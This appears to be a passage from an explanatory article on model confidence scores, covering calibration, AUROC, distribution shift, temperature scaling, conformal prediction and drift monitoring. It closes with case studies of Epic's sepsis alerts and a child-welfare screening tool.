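| Rule | An error loses 1 | An error loses 2 | An error loses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 400 | 100 | −800 |
| Judge by plausibility | 405 | 180 | −495 |
| Score with the well-placed cut-off | 440 | 320 | −40 |
| Inflated score at face value | 410 | 155 | −610 |
| Well-placed cut-off and plausibility, with independent errors | 414 | 324 | 54 |

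If an error loses only 1, even the inflated score does slightly better than plausibility, because it accepts more right answers. If an error loses 5, only the combined test does better than rejecting every answer. The table uses the same acceptance rates throughout, but a sensible user would raise the score's cut-off as the loss per error grew.

### When the score is good enough

To replace the reader's judgement at a given set of costs, the score must usually be better than the reader at separating right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates in the example correspond to an AUROC of about 0.58 for the reader and 0.70 for the score. Steyvers and colleagues found AUROCs close to the first figure for people and slightly above the second for the models.

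Newer models don't always have this advantage. *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics questions had an AUROC of 0.50 when the model gave it before answering and 0.79 when it gave it afterwards. A company that collected the score before the model answered would be better off with an ordinary reader's judgement.

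Asking a model afterwards how confident it is doesn't help if it can't recognise its errors on that task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write* (2026) tested six leading models on a task that involved guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The models differed in their average confidence, so a high score was a better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

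Upgrading a model can also improve its answers while making its confidence scores less useful for finding errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared ordinary models with versions that reason before answering. Reasoning improved precision, the share of the output that was correct, by 78% and reduced calibration error by 61%, but it also reduced AUROC by 23%. That reduction would take an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.58, similar to a reader's AUROC. The upgrade could still be worthwhile because there would be fewer errors to find.

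The score can be a better guide than plausibility even if the cut-off is imperfect. In the example, if the acceptance rates changed steadily between the good cut-off and the inflated one, the score would remain better until the user accepted about 93% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones. So a user who knows only that the scores are inflated may gain from a moderate correction, but needs labelled answers to be sure.

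### Errors that look plausible to the model as well

A model's confidence score might be low mainly for answers that a reader would already find suspicious. It would then give little protection against the most persuasive errors. There is evidence that a model's ability to detect errors depends on how plausible they are.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, then asked it whether each of its answers was correct. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers then gave it wrong answers that it had not written. They measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones using *d′*, which is 0 at chance and has no upper limit. The model's *d′* was 5.08 when the wrong answers were unrelated to the question, 2.57 when they were plausible,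 and only 1.67 when they were its own.

The model's own errors may be the hardest to detect partly because they are the most plausible to it, but it may also favour its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of the four options for a multiple-choice question. Only one option could be right, so the figures should have added up to 100%. On average, they totalled 135% to 243% when the answers appeared to come from the user, and 198% to 315% when they appeared to come from the model itself.

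These totals suggest that stated confidence works partly like a rating of plausibility. Four options can all sound likely, but they can't each have a 60% chance of being the only right answer. This is an inference, and the paper itself treats the totals as signs of overconfidence and inconsistency.

Arguments also affect language models' plausibility ratings, as they do people's. When Palta and colleagues showed their arguments to 17 models, an argument for a wrong answer raised the models' ratings of that answer more than it raised people's. Unlike people, the models also rated right answers higher after an argument for them. But the ratings of wrong answers rose more, so the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers still shrank.

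However, a model's confidence reflects more than how easily it produced an answer. Gemma's stated confidence predicted which of its wrong answers it would identify as wrong (AUROC 0.74), while its token probabilities did not (0.48). When the researchers asked for a second answer, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model must therefore have used some information that hadn't determined its first answer. A reader who judges an answer by its fluency lacks that information, so the reader and the model won't always make the same mistakes.

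Even Gemma's poor error detection could be more useful than a reader's judgement. If Gemma's rates carried over to the example of 1,000 answers, a user would accept 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. The result would be worth 686 − 2 × 204 = 278, compared with 180 for the reader's judgement.

A score can also keep its advantage over the reader's judgement when errors become more persuasive. Suppose that every answer the score passes in the example also looks plausible. The score then rejects all 75 implausible errors and 105 of the 225 plausible ones. If a new model made 300 errors, all plausible, and the score passed plausible errors at the same rate, it would pass about 160 and its value would fall from 320 to 560 − 2 × 160 = 240. The reader would accept all 300, and the value of the reader's judgement would fall from 180 to 630 − 2 × 300 = 30.

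The score would lose this advantage if it let through nearly all the plausible errors, as an agreement score does when a model gives the same persuasive wrong answers every time.

### Experiments that combined the two cues

None of the experiments described here directly compared an inflated confidence score with a misleading impression of plausibility. Park, Deng and colleagues came close in *Critical or Compliant* (2025) by varying both the quality of a model's reasoning and how confident it sounded. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a moral situation, then the model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

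People reported an error in 16% of the sound explanations, 39% of those with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. A missing step may be harder to notice because the rest of the text still reads well.

The researchers also randomly varied whether the reasoning had a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39%, which would lower a 50% chance to 38%. The confident tone had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system. The main analysis combined sound and flawed explanations, so people may have become less willing to report errors in general rather than worse at finding them.

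This experiment shows that a confident tone can make people less critical of what they read, but not whether confidence or plausibility is the better guide. That is because the participants judged moral questions, which often have no agreed answer, and the tone was random rather than based on any measure of confidence. A real confidence score, even an inflated one, can still be higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones.

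The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues has a similar limitation. It included answers with a statement of confidence, either alone or with an explanation, but the confidence was unrelated to correctness. People did poorly with both, which shows that an explanation doesn't make up for uninformative confidence. The experiment didn't test scores that were inflated but informative.

Researchers could test this directly by showing the same answers to four groups. The first would see only the answers, the second would also see explanations, the third would see inflated confidence scores instead of explanations, and the fourth would see both. The researchers would then compare how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. Participants would need to be able to reject or check an answer, since otherwise they couldn't act on a warning.

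Researchers could study the overlap between the two cues without a new experiment. Steyvers and colleagues have published data that include people's estimates and the models' confidence for the same answers, so anyone could count how many of the wrong answers that people trusted also had high scores.

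## Do confidence scores keep their meaning after release?

A company can only test its scores on past cases. After release, the inputs, the model and its users can all change. If predictions scored 0.95 used to be right 95% of the time and are now right 85% of the time, users still see 0.95 on the screen.

### How calibrated scores become miscalibrated

A new mix of inputs can ruin calibration even if the system works as it did in testing. In an earlier example, readings with the same score were right 95% of the time for printed invoices but only 55% for handwritten ones. Suppose the company has recalibrated this score to the overall rate of 85%, and handwritten invoices then grow from a quarter of these readings to half. Only 75% of the readings are now right, but their score is still 85%. If the threshold for accepting a reading is 80%, the company will accept these readings when it should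 check them.

A changed base rate has a similar effect. Suppose a clinic's model flags 80% of patients who have flu and 10% of those who don't. In January, 20% of patients have flu, so the clinic calibrates the score for flagged patients to 67%. By May, only 5% have it:

| Per 1,000 patients | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with flu | 200 | 50 |
| Flagged, with flu | 160 | 40 |
| Flagged, without flu | 80 | 95 |
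| Actual rate among flagged patients | 67% | 30% |

AUROC stays the same, because the model still flags the same share of people with flu and the same share of people without it. A clinic that knows the new base rate can correct the score by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. Here the multiplier is (5/95) ÷ (20/80), or 0.21, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 0.42 to 1, a probability of 30%. The correction is right only if the model still scores people with and without flu as it did in January.

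Updating a model can also change what its scores mean. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed three models through training, including a version of Llama 3 that they fine-tuned on science questions. Calibration error on held-out data was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. A company that keeps training a model after release could therefore lose the calibration it had tested for only a small gain in accuracy.

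Users can change the mix of inputs. People who come to trust a chatbot may start asking it harder questions, which lowers the share of correct answers at a given score. Clerks who learn that the invoice reader does poorly on handwriting may type in handwritten invoices themselves, and its accuracy at a given score then rises because it handles fewer hard cases.

The company may not see any of this if it learns outcomes only for some cases, as the clerk does by checking only low-scoring fields. Acting on a score can also change the outcome. Suppose a calibrated score gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a stroke without treatment, and a treatment halves that risk. If doctors treat all of them, about 20 have a stroke, and the score looks twice as high as it should be. Recalibrating it to 20% could lead doctors to stop treating similar patients who would benefit.

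AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps, raise the same problem if they stop whenever their confidence is low, because nobody finds out whether the abandoned tasks would have succeeded. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends switching off the stopping rule during evaluation or correcting for the missing cases. A simpler solution to the clerk's problem is to check some of the accepted fields at random. At $2 each, 85 checks would cost $170.

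### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling recalibrates scores with one adjustable number, the temperature *T*. For a yes-or-no question, it converts the score into log-odds, divides them by *T* and converts the result back into a probability. With *T* = 2, a score of 95% becomes 81%, because its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.47, and a score of 70% becomes 60%. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. When there are several options, the method divides the model's raw score for each option by *T* before turning the scores into probabilities.

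Engineers choose *T* by trying different values on labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest log loss. Log loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to what actually happened.

Temperature scaling assumes that outputs with a given score will be right as often in use as they were in the labelled cases. If they aren't, the old temperature is wrong, and a new one may not fix the scores. No temperature can turn the clinic's 67% into 30%, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a score across 50%. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, could make this correction by subtracting 1.56 from the log-odds.

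### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of options instead of a single score. To build sets that contain the right option 90% of the time, engineers could use 99 labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on:

1. For each case, record the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. Sort these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.30.
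3. For a new case, keep every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

If the new case comes from the same source as the others, the probability the model gives to its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. So it has a 90% chance of ranking in the top 90, and when it does, the set contains the right option. This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

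The assumption that old and new cases are interchangeable in this way is called exchangeability, and it fails under distribution shift. If the new cases are harder, the model more often scores the right option below 0.30, so the sets omit it more than 10% of the time.

A company might accept an answer automatically when its set contains only one option. Even without a shift, the 90% guarantee doesn't limit errors among these answers to 10%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets leave out the right answer. If 500 of the 1,000 sets contain only one option, and 80 of those 500 leave out the right answer, then 16% of the accepted answers are wrong.

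### Similar rankings, different error rates

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on language models that choose from a list of options. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters to classify news, judge film reviews and answer two kinds of questions. They fitted a temperature on the same tasks, then tested the models on nine kinds of shift. These included bank customers' requests to be sorted into 77 categories, news with unusual proportions of each topic, and familiar questions with the options reordered.

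After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.018 on the familiar tasks, but 0.108 on the bank requests and 0.114 on financial tweets. The original model's ECE was much higher on both, at 0.472 and 0.582. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the smaller model's improvement on these unfamiliar tasks, whereas Xie and colleagues saw the opposite effect late in training. A company therefore can't assume that an update will either improve or worsen calibration.

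The researchers then set a limit of 10% on errors among accepted answers. They compared two scores, the probability of the chosen option and a learned score that also used the lead over the second option, the number of options and how widely the probabilities were spread. For both, they chose cut-offs from labelled cases in the same way, allowing for sampling error. A third rule accepted an answer when its conformal set contained only one option. Nine kinds of shift and three training runs gave 27 tests for each model size:

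| Rule | Answers accepted (0.6B) | Errors among them (0.6B) | Tests above 10% (0.6B) | Answers accepted (4B) | Errors among them (4B) | Tests above 10% (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Probability of chosen option | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Single-option conformal set | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |

The conformal sets exceeded the limit in a third to a half of the tests, partly because they aren't guaranteed to control this kind of error.

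The difference between the first two rows is more surprising, because the two scores separated errors from correct answers almost equally well. On the smaller model, both had an AUROC of about 0.75 for detecting errors, but one broke the limit three times as often. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a cut-off on the highest probability doesn't transfer well between tasks with different numbers of options. Because a single cut-off had to work for all the tasks, detecting errors well within each one was not enough.

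The 27 tests are not independent, because they reused the same questions for each training run. The learned score also isn't always the better choice. On Phi-4-mini, a third model that the researchers didn't fine-tune, the probability of the chosen option never broke the 10% limit.

After some shifts, no confidence cut-off worked well. On the bank requests and financial tweets, even among the 5% of the smaller model's answers with the highest confidence scores, 30% to 60% were wrong.

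### Changes of language and subject

Recalibration can make scores worse when the new cases differ from those that supplied the correction. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this with up to nine models that reason before answering. They recalibrated scores on one group of languages or one collection of questions and tested them on another. They had no labels of correctness, so they used agreement between two answers to the same question as a substitute. The table gives the average ECE after each kind of change:

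| Score | Language | Mathematics collection | General question collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, unadjusted | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, recalibrated before the change | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Score learned from internal values, then recalibrated | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 other answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities on mathematics from 0.102 to 0.045 when it was fitted and tested on the same collection. When it was fitted on one mathematics collection and tested on the other, it raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. The correction still helped after a change of language or between the general collections, so an old correction is sometimes better than none.

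The agreement score has no fitted correction that could go out of date, which may be why it did best. But computing it requires 100 extra answers to each question.

### Errors over many steps

An agent needs a score for a task it hasn't finished, and calibrated scores for the individual steps don't provide one. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a calibrated 50% chance of success, and needs both to succeed. Multiplying the scores gives 25%, but that assumes that the steps are independent. In general, if the steps have chances *p*₁ and *p*₂ of success,

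chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two outcomes. If both steps depend on the same fact and always succeed or fail together, *ρ* is 1 and the task succeeds 50% of the time. If each step succeeds only when the other fails, *ρ* is −1 and the task never succeeds. The step scores are perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

To see how well agents judge a whole task, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* asked four models to estimate their chance of final success at every step. Two of them answered questions by searching for information, in up to six steps. The other two did simulated household tasks, in up to 50 steps. The table shows how far their estimates were above or below the actual success rate, in percentage points:

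| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, questions | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, household tasks | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household tasks | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four were badly overconfident in the late steps, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 steps. This is probably because the base rate of success changes during a task. On the household tasks, successful attempts usually ended early, so most attempts still running near the limit were going to fail, and the models' estimates didn't fall enough to reflect this. For Qwen and Llama, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than the models' estimates did, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's estimates and 0.29 for Llama's.

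A single recalibration for all steps can hide overconfidence at late steps. For Qwen2.5, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late scores almost as overconfident as before, because few attempts lasted that long. A company would need to check the scores separately for early and late steps.

One model can also be overconfident and underconfident at the same time. In the late steps of the household tasks, both models scored their individual actions too low while their estimates for the whole task were far too high. They typically made their first mistake 20% to 35% of the way through, with an average confidence in that action of about 85%. No more than 10% of the tasks with a mistake ended in success. A warning that came only in the late steps would usually be too late to save the task.

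### Detecting drift

Stable miscalibration needs only one correction. If an invoice reader's scores are always ten points too high, the company can measure the error once and subtract it. When miscalibration drifts, a correction eventually becomes wrong. If the clinic changes its flu score from 67% to 30% in May and leaves the correction in place, the score will be 37 points too low the following January. The clinic has to detect each change in the error before it can correct the scores.

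Some monitors don't need to know which answers were right. Saeed and colleagues tested six of them on streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 shifted ones. The five that tracked the model's confidence or how unfamiliar the inputs looked almost never detected a change in the proportions of news topics, raising an alarm in at most 1% of those streams. Each story still looked ordinary, and the model's confidence had not changed.

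The sixth monitor used a chi-squared test to compare how often the model predicted each label in the last 50 cases with its usual rates. It caught 95% of these changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases on average. It raised false alarms in 6% and 10%, respectively, of streams where nothing had changed.

The missed changes did little damage in this test, since the smaller model still classified about 90% of the news stories correctly. But the clinic example shows how such a change can do harm without reducing accuracy. Between January and May, the model's average confidence in its answers, flu or no flu, rises from 88% to 91%, and its accuracy from 88% to 89.5%. These averages don't reveal that by May most of the patients it flags do not have flu. A test on predicted labels could detect the change, because the share of patients flagged falls from 24%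 to 13.5%.

A monitor that compares scores with outcomes can measure calibration directly, but repeated testing produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would raise about 18 a year on a stable model. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes a monitor that limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to 5%. It works on models that predict a range of values. For each case, it records where the outcome fell within the predicted range and ranks that position among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor keeps a running measure of the evidence against this and raises an alarm when the measure reaches 20 times its starting value.

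Farran's monitor is designed not to react to stable miscalibration, so a model that was always overconfident would never trigger it. A company would also need an ordinary calibration test. If the monitor doesn't detect a change quickly, it can miss it entirely, because the new cases gradually become part of the record it compares later cases against. In Farran's simulations, it took much longer to react when only some kinds of input had changed.

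*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes a control chart that signals when a model loses calibration, and *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a method that updates its estimate of calibration error as delayed labels arrive. No method of this kind can react before the outcomes are known, so if a lender learns after a year whether a borrower has repaid, its monitor is a year behind.

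### What repairs need

Recalibrating on recent cases is the most direct repair, and a few labels can be enough if the correction is simple. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models that judge whether another model's answer is right, and moved them between eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, programming and summaries. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task had a harm rate of 9%, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the old task. The two methods also differ in how many numbers they adjust, so the newer labels may not explain the whole difference.

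Other uses needed more labelled data. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) used 625 labelled posts from Reddit and 286 from Twitter to recalibrate a mental health classifier for new platforms. Retraining the classifier on labelled posts did much more than recalibration to restore its ability to tell categories apart. Similarly, in the agent experiments, recalibrating Qwen2.5's estimates with 25 labelled attempts usually improved calibration, and using 200 almost always did, but neither improved discrimination.

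Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled cases alone. Suppose answers with a certain score could be right either 25% or 75% of the time, and the inputs and scores would look the same in both situations. Whatever confidence the company assigns to those answers, it will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of the situations. A correction without labels, like the clinic's adjustment for the base rate, must rely on an assumption about what stayed the same.

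Labels are also better used to fix the scores than to prove them wrong. Comparing accuracy on the old and new tasks sometimes proves that calibration has failed, but even with 1,024 labels, Afrin and Shihab's test did so in only 13% of the cases where it should have.

Checking each group separately can find errors that cancel out overall, but it multiplies the number of outcomes needed. If distinguishing 70% from 80% takes about 85 outcomes, a company with five suppliers and three score levels needs about 1,275 for all 15 combinations. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that reduces the work by keeping running totals for groups of patients with similar predicted risks. In simulations, the test detected a model with overly extreme predictions 99% of the time after 2,000 patients. To follow drift, a hospital would restart the totals every month or quarter.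 The flu clinic would need 2,000 patients in one season to have the same chance of detecting such a model.

Small samples from each group can also make a model look more reliable than it is. After training their models on new tasks, Saeed and colleagues used 160 labelled cases from each task to set the confidence cut-off for answering. On requests that often matched none of the listed options, the smaller model answered 44.5% of cases and got 4.5% of those wrong. But on financial tweets, it answered only 1.2% of cases and got 40% of those wrong, although the error limit was 10%.

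Developers can set a stricter cut-off before any new labels arrive, but the system will then give fewer automatic answers. Saeed and colleagues calculated one cut-off from the familiar tasks and another from two different tasks. Always using the stricter one broke the 10% limit in 3 of 27 tests on the smaller model and 2 of 27 on the larger, compared with 4 and 6 under their usual rule. On the larger model, the share of answers accepted fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. They noticed this advantage only when analysing the results, so it needs another test.

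A stricter cut-off helps less when the model is confident in its wrong answers. On general exam questions, switching to a stricter cut-off after an alarm reduced the share of streams that broke the 10% limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. Lowering the limit to 5% didn't solve the problem either. In most training runs, about 400 labelled cases were too few to show that any cut-off would meet the 5% limit, so on shifted data the smaller model answered nothing and the larger one answered only 1.4% of cases.

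## What deployed systems have shown

Hospitals, a child-welfare hotline and police departments have acted on faulty scores, and researchers, reporters and lawyers have documented some of the consequences. Miscalibration was only one of the faults. Some scores separated cases poorly, some alert thresholds suited one hospital but not another, and some people treated scores as probabilities when they were not.

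### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US patients, offers hospitals a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. The model updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

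Epic gave its customers reason to read its sepsis score as a percentage. A company spokesperson told TechTarget that the model works by "indicating the probability of a likelihood of sepsis". CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) gives Epic's results for thresholds of "four percent" and 40 percent.

In 2021, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,000 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients, and only 12% of those had sepsis. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's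 Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The researchers called both calibration and discrimination poor, but discrimination was the harder problem because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more sepsis cases. Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. However, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that 6 was the threshold Epic recommended.

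If staff make one decision per hospital stay, the alert narrowly passes Hoessly's test, which requires a model to beat both checking everyone and checking no one. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is worth checking at a 6% risk of sepsis, which is what the alert's threshold of 6 means if the score is a percentage. Sepsis occurred in 12% of flagged patients and about 5.5% of the others, so following the alert is slightly better than checking everyone. But the model produces new scores all day. Staff who re-examined patients each time the score exceeded 6 would examine 109 for each one who developed sepsis in the next four hours. That rate is below 1%, so staff who think a check is worthwhile only at a 6% risk would do better to ignore the alert.

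Doctors had also recognised much of the sepsis without help. Of the sepsis patients the model missed, 60% still received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, or about one for every 37 patients it flagged. Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's defence, arguing that live alerts might have prevented the delays in their treatment. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how much 37 interruptions disrupt a ward.

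Later work suggests why the model had looked better in Epic's tests. Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study by Wiens and colleagues of the scores of 77,000 patients. AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered, so a high score could be right but come too late to help.

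The timing was no better in two Houston emergency departments where staff received the alerts throughout 2023. Ostermayer and colleagues found that, among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Of the patients with an alert, 7.6% developed sepsis within the next six hours.

The University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, when nurses complained of too many, EHRIntelligence reports. Across 24 hospitals, total alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of COVID-19, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*, and the share of patients who triggered one rose from 9% to 21%. The wards had fewer routine surgical patients and more very sick ones, so a threshold that staff had previously tolerated now led to much more frequent interruptions.

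### A randomised trial of the same model

The strongest evidence that the first version could help comes from MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, which ran the score for nine months before showing it to anyone. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) reports that a threshold of 5 caught 89.5% of the patients with a suspected infection who later died or spent three days in intensive care. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the other patients with a suspected infection. The alert came before the first antibiotics in 54% of cases, so some patients could have been treated sooner.

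The hospital then assigned emergency patients at random, using the last digit of an internal identification number. The software calculated a score for everyone, but staff saw the alert for only half of the patients. For that half, it also notified a pharmacist. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, give the main results for 598 patients:

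| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 313 | 285 |
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 |

Both differences would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.039 and p = 0.011). Deaths in hospital fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, but that difference could easily arise by chance in a trial this small. The two groups received antibiotics about equally often, so the alerts seem to have made treatment faster without making it more common.

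MetroHealth's planners "fought the urge to show numbers", in Tarabichi's words, and displayed only an alert or no alert, so nobody in the trial had to interpret a number. The hospital had also tested its threshold on its own patients. The trial's result therefore fits the view that discrimination and a locally chosen threshold matter more than calibration.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the score, because the intervention also included a pharmacist. The median delay between ordering and giving antibiotics also fell, from 0.7 hours to 0.4, and a pharmacist can shorten that delay whether or not the model is any good. A third group, with pharmacists but no alerts, would have separated the two effects.

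In a smaller comparison elsewhere, the model made little difference to how soon about 200 patients received antibiotics, according to Burgin, a doctor at Louisiana State University who presented the results at a 2022 conference (The Hospitalist, 2022).

### The second version and its thresholds

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUROC fell only slightly when the researchers counted just the scores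 from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

They then looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in each system:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
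| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert only in Michigan. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed more of its sepsis cases, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory's staff more false alarms. Both problems would come mainly from the choice of threshold, which each hospital could have improved by testing the model on its own patients.

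The scores are also too high if someone reads them as percentages. Every flagged patient at Emory had scored at least 37, but only 25% had sepsis. The scores are too high to some extent in all four systems. Staff who saw the alerts may have prevented some of the sepsis, as in the earlier stroke example, but that can't explain the results from Tufts Medicine in Boston, where the model ran without anyone seeing its output. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues found that only 14.5% of the Tufts patients who scored 25 or more had sepsis (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

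Tuttle and colleagues state that the second version's score is not an absolute probability. If so, a nurse who takes a score of 40 to mean a 40% chance is misusing a ranking, and it would be wrong to call the score overconfident. The mistake is understandable, given how Epic described the first version.

The Tufts data also show that a model that keeps producing new scores can look much better under one measure than another. AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, using the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they tested at each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The hourly method produced about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 under the first method. It is closer to what ward staff experience, because they have to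 respond to each alert without knowing how the stay will end.

Hospitals often let staff temporarily mute alerts to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting after each alert, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often have an early false alert, and muting alerts after it also silences a later, useful one.

Neither team studied whether the second version changed treatment or saved lives. Wong and colleagues recorded what happened to patients after hospitals switched versions, but they had no comparison group without alerts.

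### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical model has helped them by using county records about the family to estimate the chance that someone will report the child again and the chance that the county will remove the child from the home. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and workers see the highest score for any child in the report.

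A score of 20 means that the estimate is in the top 5%, whatever the actual chance is, so this score isn't a probability either. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault sometimes made database queries return zero instead of a family's actual history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one workers saw. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close. But the fault affected only some families, so it put cases in the wrong order, which ordinary recalibration can't repair.

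Workers decided whether to investigate each of the 11,802 reports in the analysis. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the number of investigators limited the total. But the investigation rate for reports that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp increase in the month the county introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no other change at that time that would explain the increase, so the tool seems to have influenced decisions.

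The workers did not follow the displayed scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% of those in the second. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated families that should have had the mandatory label about as often as when the label appeared.

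Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. When the software wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they still went ahead 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with the label. Some of these investigations may not have been mistakes, because the family's correct score could have been just below the cut-off. Below the top scores, there was no clear sign that workers corrected for overstated risk.

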